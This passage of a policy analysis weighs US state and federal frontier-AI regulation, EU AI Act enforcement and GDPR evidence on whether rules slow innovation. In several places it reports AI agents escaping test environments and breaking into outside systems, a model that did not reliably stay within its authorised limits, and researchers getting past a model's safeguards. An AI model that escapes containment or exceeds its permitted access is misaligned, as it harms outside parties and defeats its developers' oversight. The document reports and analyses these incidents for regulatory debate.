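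A more serious flaw in the tax figure is that it credits preemption with the whole forecast benefit of AI. The calculation starts from a Penn Wharton forecast that AI will raise US output by 1.5% by 2035. That forecast was about AI's total effect and did not mention preemption. Wagener labelled the resulting path "GDP With Federal Preemption" and compared it with a path that had none of this gain, as if AI would add nothing to the economy for ten years unless Congress overrode the states.

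His own assumption about adoption gives a much smaller number. If preemption raises adoption by 20%, the economic gain rises in proportion, and the Penn Wharton forecast describes the world with preemption, then preemption accounts for one-sixth of the gain, since 20 is one-sixth of 120. The extra tax revenue would be about $94 billion instead of $561 billion, and even that figure depends on the unsupported 20%.

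Wagener had made a similar calculation six months earlier in CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025) and got a very different result.

| | May 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity gain for workers using AI | 25% | 15% |
| Increase in adoption from preemption | 20% | 20% |
| Contractor savings | $65 billion | $39 billion |
| Source of the growth forecast | Goldman Sachs | Penn Wharton |
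| Extra tax revenue | $204 billion | $561 billion |
| Total | $269 billion | $600 billion |

The total more than doubled because Wagener used a different growth forecast and let the annual gain build up over the decade, not because of new state laws. In May he had counted the same $120 billion of extra output every year.

The November paper reports that states introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131, but neither half of its calculation uses those numbers, so the result does not depend on how many laws states enacted. The count comes from a list last updated on 10 July 2025, before any of the three frontier laws had been signed. Wagener warned that new state laws would conflict with one another, but he did not name two that did.

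His argument is also mainly about businesses that use AI, such as a consulting firm whose California and Texas offices might have to follow different rules. SB 53 regulates the companies that train frontier models, so a consulting firm that uses someone else's model has no duties under it. The patchwork objection may be stronger against the many state laws on other uses of AI, such as New York's rules for chatbots, but evidence about those laws would not show that the frontier laws are costly.

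### Massachusetts and evaluation every four months

A Massachusetts proposal would create a larger difference between states. In July 2026 the state Senate passed an economic development bill that would require leading developers to undergo an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt AI development, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026).

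The Massachusetts proposal includes an annual compliance check like the one in Illinois, but its evaluators would also judge how dangerous the models are, so a developer could not earn a good review just by following a weak framework.

Anthropic called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". The company wants states to adopt stricter rules while there is no federal standard. OpenAI opposed the reviews, and The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* placed Google on the same side.

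OpenAI objected mainly that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people from the attacks lawmakers fear. Such a slowdown would be a wrongful delay. But the state could not use a bad review to stop development, so any delay would have to come from preparing for reviews or from a company's reluctance to release a model before a review was finished. Ryan reported no estimate from OpenAI of how long the delay would be.

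Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, compared the Illinois audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it. He was right that the Massachusetts reviews would be more frequent and more intrusive. But the comparison is misleading about delay, because customers can keep using a model while evaluators test a copy, which isn't possible with a car whose engine is in pieces.

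OpenAI also wanted states to adopt a uniform standard in line with the Illinois law. This is a change from 2024, when it opposed SB 1047, which also included an annual audit but had stricter duties as well. OpenAI's new position also suggests that states could create uniform rules without Congress by copying an existing law.

The patchwork objection is stronger here than against the three enacted laws. If ten states each required their own evaluators to review a developer's models every 120 days, the developer would face about 30 reviews a year, or about three if the states accepted one another's reviews.

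As of 20 August 2026, neither the Massachusetts House nor Governor Maura Healey had agreed to the provision. Healey had left it out of her original economic development proposal, and she was trying to attract AI companies to the state.

### Progress since January 2026

The pace of AI progress since SB 53 took effect in January 2026 is weak evidence for or against the claim that the law slowed it. One measure of that pace is an index published by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which combines models' scores on many tests. A change in the index's growth rate could be mistaken for an effect of the law.

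The index would be poor at detecting delay. If SB 53 delayed every new model by two weeks, the index would fall two weeks behind and then rise as fast as before. A two-week delay is also too short to notice when major models come out months apart. Because the frontier of the index follows the best models, it could keep rising even if the law had led a weaker competitor to give up.

There is also little reason to expect a large effect so soon. According to SB 53's findings, the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. Before the law took effect, developers had also planned many of the models they released in early 2026 and bought the computing power for them. Any effect on investment would take longer to appear, and by then the New York and Illinois laws would also be in force.

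From January 2027, the law requires California's Office of Emergency Services to publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The summaries will help show whether companies are reporting incidents, but not how many the law prevented.

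## Federal proposals to test models before release

The state laws in California, New York and Illinois let developers decide whether to release a model. In 2026 the federal debate turned to whether the government should examine models before release. The White House, which until then had mostly opposed AI regulation, brought the comparison with drugs into that debate.

### "Just like an FDA drug"

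In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its new model, Mythos, could find and exploit flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for decades. The company gave access to only a handful of partner firms. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said on Fox Business that the administration was considering an executive order on such models. Taken literally, his proposal was for premarket approval. He wanted developers to release the models after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as Federal News Network's *WH 'studying' AI security executive order* reported.

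The government had few people to test models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal unit that tests models under voluntary agreements, had completed 40 evaluations by then. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, said the center had about 30 staff and that its funding since 2024 totaled $30 million. The institute wanted Congress to give the center $50 million to $100 million a year.

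Understaffing would add to the delays the industry objects to, because models would have to queue for review. If one review occupied six people for a month, 30 staff could handle five models at once, and a sixth developer would have to wait for staff to become free, regardless of its model's safety.

### The order of 2 June

In May, Trump cancelled a stricter version of his executive order on AI and cybersecurity, saying it could have hurt American competitiveness. The version he signed on 2 June encourages developers to give the government early access to their models but does not require it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Agencies can have a model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other "trusted partners", according to A&O Shearman's *White House issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity*. Because the order deals with cybersecurity, it does not set up tests for biological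 weapons or loss of control. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* notes that the order also gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities and deciding which models to cover. Because the process is classified, a developer may not know exactly what the government is measuring.

David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar and still an adviser, did much to narrow the order, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order*. He secured a shorter testing period of 30 days, kept the scheme voluntary when others wanted it compulsory, and limited it to advanced models. He and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for language to rule out licensing. Under the resulting clause, nothing in that section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing,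 preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

A compulsory 30-day review would have added little delay for a developer that already gave the government early access. Keeping the review voluntary mainly helps developers in a hurry, who can skip it just when a rushed release makes it most useful. The licensing clause prevents officials from using that part of the order to create a licence, but it doesn't stop Congress from creating one or limit the government's existing powers under other laws. The administration used one of those powers ten days later.

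### The suspension of Fable 5

On 12 June the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two models it had launched days earlier. To be sure of complying, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. The order relied on export-control law, and the law firm Greenberg Traurig described it as the first known US use of those powers in this way.

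TechCentral reported that researchers at Amazon had got past one of Fable 5's safeguards. By Anthropic's account, they had simply asked the model to read code and fix its flaws. The model identified vulnerabilities and in one case wrote code to exploit them. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic described the flaws it had seen in a demonstration as minor and already known, and said other public models could find them too. It also complained that the government's letter had not explained the security concern in any detail. Anthropic had a commercial interest in making these claims. The government relaxed the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic had restored access by the next day, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

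Anthropic still saw a role for the government, but wanted the power to block unsafe models to come with a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It warned that if officials recalled a model whenever someone found a narrow way around its safeguards, new releases would essentially stop across the industry. The R Street Institute feared that the government could now use export controls against any AI company that became "inconvenient".

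The argument that improvised intervention harms innovation more than a known procedure depends on the harm from unpredictability, not on the number of days lost. A 30-day review of ten models would cause up to 300 days of delay in total, while this suspension lasted 18 days for each of two models. But a developer can plan around a 30-day review, whereas customers who had built Fable 5 into their products had no warning of the suspension. The argument is plausible, but one suspension can't show how much investment such uncertainty deters.

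A known procedure would also have to limit what the government could do afterwards. Anthropic had worked with the US government and Britain's AI Security Institute to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the suspension still happened.

### Who would decide, and how quickly

The main proposals give the final decision to different people.

| Proposal | Who decides | How long it may take | What a refusal means |
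|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's agency, June | A federal agency, using outside evaluations | No fixed period | The agency blocks or restricts the model, possibly only through a court |
| Hassabis's standards body, July | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Up to 30 days | Nothing binding at first; later, no release in the US |
| FRONTIER Act, July | The developer, unless the Commerce Secretary finds an imminent catastrophic risk | No wait before release; emergency orders last 45 or 90 days | The Secretary suspends or restricts the model, and the developer can appeal |
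| Anthropic's draft bill, October | The federal government, with outside evaluators reviewing models | No fixed period in the framework it follows | The government blocks the release |

### Amodei's agency

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that frontier models resemble "cars, airplanes, or drugs" because they are useful products that can kill many people if companies design them badly. He chose the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, as his model for a regulator.

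Anthropic (2026) published a detailed framework alongside the essay. It covers models trained with more than 10^25 operations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research. The threshold for training operations in the state laws is ten times higher. Developers and outside evaluators would assess four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse.

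Anthropic's framework is milder than the aviation comparison suggests, because it would not require a developer to get approval before releasing a model. An aircraft maker needs an FAA certificate before an airline can fly passengers in a new type of aircraft. Under the framework, a developer would publish its own test results when it released a model, and an outside evaluator would review the risk reports that the developer published every six months. The agency could act if the developer had skipped these steps or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. In one version, the agency would have to sue to block a model.

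Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to protect its own dominance. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt most start-ups, but they would cover a newcomer that spent more than $1 billion a year on research before it had any customers. Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior AI adviser until the end of June, objected to the whole approach, telling the Financial Times that "there will not be an FDA for AI". OpenAI had published a milder plan eight days before Anthropic's. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) pointed out that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a release.

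Amodei wants drug regulators to move faster. He says a drug candidate typically takes seven to eight years to pass through the regulatory process, and he fears that AI will produce more candidates than the FDA can handle. He treats AI and drugs differently because AI's dangers are new and growing quickly, while drug regulators may be too pessimistic about the safer medicines that AI could help design. But his criticism of drug regulators also shows how a regulator can keep rules that suited an earlier period, and an AI agency could do the same.

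### Hassabis's standards body

On 14 July Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a different kind of regulator, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, industry-funded body that regulates US stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission.

Hassabis's *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* proposes that developers at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could release it in the US. That second stage would be premarket approval, even though a private body would run the tests. The plan would therefore start out more lenient than Anthropic's framework but end up stricter.

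The body would identify frontier models by their scores on regularly updated tests instead of by computation, which answers the complaint that a fixed computation threshold goes out of date. Models below the frontier, including those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. If the dangers became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

The chief executives of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan within a day. Bloomberg reported on 17 July that the White House was considering a similar plan, to be overseen by the Securities and Exchange Commission (Fortune, 2026).

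Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, objected to the voluntary stage, saying that if companies could choose whether to comply, the result would be "only a suggestion, not a standard". He noted that international bodies such as the Basel banking committee had worked because countries faced real consequences for ignoring them.

The second stage raises harder problems, several of which appear in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a Council on Foreign Relations article by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. They compare industry funding to banks paying the agencies that rated their securities, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis. They also argue that there is no settled science for assessing frontier models, that test scores contain errors nobody reports, and that a model can change after it passes. They would prefer to certify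 a developer's procedures and keep monitoring the developer, instead of certifying one version of a model on one day.

The paper's point about measurement supports the industry's objection to writing rules too early, but it applies mainly to rules that set a pass mark. A body that published uncertain results would mislead some readers, while one that had to use the same results to approve or reject models would sometimes ban a safe model or approve a dangerous one. The paper still supports creating the body and says the body's design problems are no reason to delay.

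Hassabis wants the rules to cover models from every country, whether open or closed, but he doesn't explain how a US body would make a Chinese developer submit its models.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. It would leave the release decision with the developer and increase oversight with the developer's size. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) sets out three tiers:

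- Every company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations would publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents.
- A company with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years would also publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor every year.
- A company with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending over the same period would also hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions were good enough.

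The verifier would ask whether a developer had reduced the danger enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard differs from Hassett's "proven safe" because it counts what users would lose if the model stayed off the market. It is hard to apply, since the verifier would have to weigh ordinary benefits against a disaster of unknown probability.

A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Commerce Secretary. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, first for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and then for 90 days on a full one. A suspension could therefore last up to 135 days before the Secretary needed a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. The bill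 would also make this process the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would help prevent another Fable 5 suspension, though an administration might still claim to be acting on different grounds.

President Trump has claimed that Congress would regulate the industry "out of business". The bill's verification costs give that claim little support. The smallest company in the top tier would have spent an average of $3.3 billion a year on development, so a verifier would have to charge $33 million a year to reach 1% of that. The penalties support the claim better. A company that broke the audit or reporting rules could owe up to $1 million a day for each violation. The smallest company in the middle tier might have averaged only $17 million a year in revenue, and the maximum penalty for one violation would reach that in 17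 days. However, such a company would have spent at least $1 billion on development.

Some supporters think the bill is too weak. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, wants the government to be able to make companies fix problems before a catastrophe is imminent. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praised the bill but found two gaps. A company that had spent far more than $10 billion could escape the top tier if it had not yet earned much revenue. Officials could also raise the computation threshold but not lower it, even if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computing power.

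The clause on state laws changed more than any other part. The sponsors' first draft, released on 4 June as the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from regulating how companies develop models. CNA reported that states could not have required testing before release. The ban would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, praised the draft, while the consumer group Public Citizen objected to relying on a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass AI protections. More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the ban.

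The July bill narrowed the ban to cover only new state requirements for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office said it was aimed at laws like those in California, New York and Illinois. The sponsors' later rewrite would keep stricter state laws in force, giving up much of the uniformity that the trade group had praised.

### Government testing and Anthropic's draft bill

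Other proposals would give the government a larger role in testing. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on 21 July to establish a framework for testing frontier models before release, with voluntary reporting of incidents. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, would let private assessors take over from the government only gradually, as a healthy market for their services developed, and insists that the government always be able to act if they fail. A larger government role avoids the conflict of interest in industry funding, but the length of a review would depend heavily on whether Congress paid for enough testers.

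In October Anthropic offered lawmakers a draft bill. It would allow a model to be blocked only if the threat came from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control, according to The Business Times. Anthropic said the bill represented its June framework, but the reported test for blocking a model is narrower, requiring an imminent risk of catastrophe rather than a "significant" one. The draft's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion match those in the FRONTIER Act. The two sides of the debate about a federal veto had therefore moved closer together, although the Trump administration was still rejecting calls for more oversight.

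### The Hugging Face breach and the developers' own pauses

In July an OpenAI agent escaped from the company's closed test environment and broke into several outside systems, including one belonging to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agent was using two OpenAI models, one an unreleased prototype, according to *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI admitted responsibility on 21 July and said it had deliberately left safeguards off for the test. Nine days later Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked three companies during tests, after a misunderstanding with a partner left the test environment connected to the internet.

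Even a perfect review before release would have come too late to prevent the harm in these incidents, which occurred while the developers were testing their models. Any rule that applies only at release has this weakness, which the FRONTIER Act partly addresses by letting the Commerce Secretary suspend development and internal use as well.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, supported Hassabis's plan about a week before the company admitted responsibility for the breach, so the breach does not explain OpenAI's support. OpenAI went further on 9 September, when it called for mandatory national regulation, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The breach may have influenced that decision, but a national rule would also serve OpenAI's older aim of replacing differing state laws.

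The developers also accepted delays that no law required. OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run of that kind until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI shelved the planned October public release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

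These pauses make it harder to argue that a leading developer could not survive a 30-day review. They are weaker evidence of how much a compulsory review would burden developers, because OpenAI and Anthropic paused work after finding problems, while a compulsory review would also delay models that turned out to be safe. A company can also end its own pause when a competitor starts to catch up, so a voluntary pause harms its business less, but the public can't rely on it as much.

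### Congress after the November election

In July, the House Science Committee approved 11 bills containing most of the rest of Obernolte and Trahan's package. None had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The FRONTIER Act went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and said the pieces could be combined for a floor vote in December. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

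Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker, had not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their authority over the subject. The new majority could pass a testing bill through the House without Republican votes, but Trump could veto it. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

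## The European Union's AI Act and the campaign to delay it

The European Union already had a law requiring tests of frontier models while Congress was still debating whether to test them. The AI Act, in force since August 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. In 2025 companies asked for a two-year delay to both sets of rules. They got a shorter delay to the rules on uses and no delay to the rules on models.

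### Rules for models and rules for uses

The Act's term for a frontier model is a general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a model is presumed to qualify if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the US state laws. The Commission, the EU's executive, can also add a model trained with fewer operations if its abilities are equivalent.

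Besides testing the model, the developer must reduce any large-scale risks, protect the model and its hardware from attack, and report serious incidents "without undue delay", according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*. It can show compliance by following a voluntary Code of Practice, written by independent experts, or by persuading the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The Code's safety chapter calls for a safety framework, a report on each model and, in most cases, testing by outside evaluators.

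A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, but it does not need the Commission's approval before releasing the model. After release, the Commission can demand access to the model, order the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn.

The rules for high-risk uses come closer to premarket approval, because a company must complete a "conformity assessment" before it sells the system. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets a loan, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page.

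| | Frontier models | High-risk uses |
|---|---|---|
| What brings a product under the rules | Computation used in training, or a Commission decision | What the system is for |
| Main step before release | Test the model and reduce its risks | Complete a conformity assessment |
| Who judges the result | The developer, subject to later review by the Commission | The company itself for most listed uses, an outside body for some products |
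| Original start | August 2025 | August 2026 and August 2027 |
| Current start | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 | December 2027 and August 2028 |

### The letter asking to "stop the clock"

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, BNP Paribas and Mercedes-Benz, asked the Commission to pause the AI Act for two years. They said that unclear and overlapping rules would discourage investment in AI and slow innovation, according to SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025). Out-Law News quoted them as asking for the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems.

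Their complaint about timing was fair. The Code meant to explain the duties for general-purpose models appeared on 10 July, 23 days before those duties were due to start on 2 August. But the Commission could not fine anyone under those duties for another year, and it had promised to treat companies that signed the Code but did not immediately carry out all of it as acting in good faith.

Most of the companies named in press reports buy AI or build it into other products, so the frontier duties would affect them mainly through their suppliers. The French developer Mistral was an exception. It signed the letter, according to Heise's *Almost 50 European company bosses call for pause in AI Act implementation*, and later signed the Code.

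Some governments also wanted more time. Poland suggested a pause and the Czech Republic called for a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. The Commission refused a general delay that July.

The campaign drew on an argument Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, made in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024). He counted about 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital markets, and argued that this burden held back European companies. His report also blamed scarce venture capital and a market still split along national lines, so it does not show how much of Europe's lag regulation caused. The AI Act could have caused almost none of it, because the Act had been in force for only a month when he published the report.

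In a speech in September 2025, Draghi himself said that the Code and the Commission's guidance had clarified developers' responsibilities, and he asked for a pause only to the high-risk rules.

### Who signed the Code

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral are among the signatories, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter and called other parts "profoundly detrimental to innovation". It objected particularly to the copyright provisions, which have little to do with catastrophic risk.

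Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He predicted that it would "throttle the development and deployment of frontier AI models in Europe".

Kaplan had some grounds for saying that the Code went further than the law. Article 55 lets a developer run its own evaluations, while the Code usually expects outside ones. His point about uncertainty is weaker, because after refusing to sign, Meta still had to obey the Act and had to convince the Commission that its own methods were good enough. The other developers' signatures suggest that they found the Code tolerable. They don't show that compliance was cheap, since refusing to sign had drawbacks too.

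### What the Omnibus postponed

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. The part on AI took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and by 12 months for AI built into regulated products. It also banned AI systems that make intimate images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reported that the ban took effect on 2 December.

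The Omnibus did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), those powers took effect on 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The campaign therefore delayed the rules that most resembled premarket approval, but not the ones that apply to frontier models.

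### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko"*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president for technology, said the office had sent questions about security to about 10 companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20. The recipients included Chinese companies. A foreign rival that sells its models in Europe must follow the same rules there, although it can avoid them elsewhere.

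The next requests concerned the summer incidents in which agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems during tests. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to a Euronews article cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026).

Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies to these cases, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research before they reach the market. A Commission official said the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the courts accept that reading, developers could still test freely as long as they kept their models contained, and the extra legal risk would fall mainly on those that lost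 control of a model.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information. Four months of correspondence provide little evidence of how strict enforcement would affect innovation.

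The AI Office has few people for its work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Under the AI Act, such a shortage delays investigations but not model releases, so it harms the public more than it harms developers.

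### Products that reached Europe late

Companies have held AI products back from Europe, which supports the claim that regulation can leave users worse off. But in three of the best-known cases, the cause was a law other than the AI Act.

| Product | What happened | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | Launched in about 180 countries in May 2023 and in the EU that July | GDPR, the EU's data protection law |
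| Meta AI assistant | Meta paused its European launch in June 2024 and went ahead in March 2025 | GDPR |
| Apple Intelligence on the iPhone | Launched in the US in October 2024 and in the EU in March 2025 | Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law |

Ireland's data protection regulator said that Google had not given it enough information about Bard's effect on privacy. The same regulator objected to Meta's plan to train models on Europeans' public Facebook and Instagram posts. Apple said the Digital Markets Act might force it to open its software to competitors in ways that would weaken users' privacy and security.

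Apple let Europeans use Apple Intelligence on Macs in October 2024, months before it did so on iPhones. The AI Act does not distinguish between Macs and iPhones, but the Digital Markets Act applied to the iPhone's operating system and not to the Mac's. The timing therefore fits Apple's explanation, though it does not prove that the Digital Markets Act left Apple no choice. Apple was also in dispute with the Commission over that act and stood to gain if customers blamed the law.

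All three products reached Europe before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, so their delays of two to nine months are evidence about the effects of privacy and competition law. A fair test of the AI Act would compare European and American launch dates for frontier models released since then, excluding delays that companies attributed to other laws or to translation.

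### Why the cost estimates differ

The best-known estimates of the Act's cost date from 2021, the year the Commission proposed it. The Commission's impact assessment put the cost of meeting the requirements at €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify compliance. Benjamin Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, gave a far higher estimate in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021). He predicted that the Act would cost €31 billion over five years, and up to €400,000 for a small company that deployed one high-risk system.

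Both sides used figures from the same study, which the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) had helped to prepare for the Commission. It found that compliance could add about 17% to the cost of a system if a company had done none of the required work. Mueller applied that percentage to forecast spending on all AI. *Clarifying the Costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021), by CEPS researchers, objected that many companies already did some of the work and that most AI would not be high-risk. The Commission expected only 5% to 15% of AI systems to be high-risk. If a tenth of spending went to such systems, compliance would add 1.7% to all AI spending, and Mueller's total would fall from €31 billion to about €3 billion.

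Mueller's €400,000 is easier to defend as a worst case. Most of it was the cost of setting up a quality management system, the written procedures and records a company uses to control its work. A small firm without such a system would face a large bill, but a firm that already had one, as many medical device makers do, would pay much less. The official figure of a few thousand euros could therefore be far too low for a start-up, just as Mueller's could be far too high for an established company.

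Neither estimate includes the cost of the frontier duties, such as testing models, because the 2021 proposal had no rules for general-purpose models. The €31 billion is the estimated cost of a different part of the law, which will not start to apply until December 2027.

### What happened after GDPR

Researchers have measured the effects of GDPR far more thoroughly than those of the AI Act. GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, governs how organisations handle personal data and sets a maximum fine of 4% of worldwide turnover.

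Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. They found that about a third of the apps left the store because of GDPR and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. They used a model of how people choose apps to estimate that the law would eventually reduce the benefit users get from apps by about a third.

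Many of the apps that left the market had few users, so the loss of a third of all apps overstates the immediate harm. The fall in new apps is more worrying because developers cannot tell in advance which ones will succeed. With half as many entering the market, some of the missing apps would probably have become popular.

The study's main weakness is the lack of a good control group. Developers sell most apps worldwide, so GDPR affected American apps as well as European ones, and the study relies largely on comparing periods before and after the law. Google also reported suspending over 66% more apps for breaking its own rules in 2018 than in 2017. Some of the decline may therefore have had other causes, but a fall of half is large enough that GDPR probably explains a good part of it. The estimate also leaves out the value of the privacy users gained.

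*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared investment in European technology start-ups with investment in American ones from July 2017 to September 2018. After GDPR took effect, the number of European deals fell by 17.6% relative to the American trend, and the average amount raised in a deal fell by 39.6%.

Those figures cover only about four months under the law, when investors may have been waiting to see how regulators would apply it. The comparison can also exaggerate the loss if money moved from Europe to the United States. Suppose start-ups in each region would have raised $100 million, and GDPR leads investors to move $10 million from Europe to the United States. European start-ups then raise $90 million and American ones $110 million. European investment is 18% lower than American investment, but Europe has lost only 10%.

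Most of this evidence does not apply well to a rule for frontier developers. GDPR applied to millions of organisations, and someone who earns a few hundred euros a year from an app may give up rather than pay a lawyer. The AI Office sent its security questions to only about 10 companies, whose models cost far more to train than the paperwork is likely to cost. GDPR is a better guide to the Act's lighter duties on documentation and copyright, which generally apply to models trained with at least 10^23 operations, so they also affect smaller developers. The Commission has limited that effect by treating a company that modifies someone else's model as a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation.

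The investment study is more relevant, because investors in a large developer can also hold back when they do not know how a regulator will interpret a new law. If the AI Act had this effect, investment should have weakened more around August 2025 or August 2026 in developers that depend heavily on European sales than in others. Mistral would be the obvious company to watch, but one company is too small a sample to separate the law's effect from other influences.

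## The 1962 drug law and the fall in new medicines

The United States has reviewed the safety of new medicines before sale since 1938, and in 1962 Congress turned that review into full premarket approval. Launches of new drugs then fell by more than half. The best-known attempt to measure how much of the fall the law caused is *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), by Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles. He concluded that the law caused the whole fall and left patients worse off. Reason's *Trends* (1973) reported that Milton Friedman publicised the findings in a Newsweek column that suggested abolishing the FDA.

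### Thalidomide and the two laws

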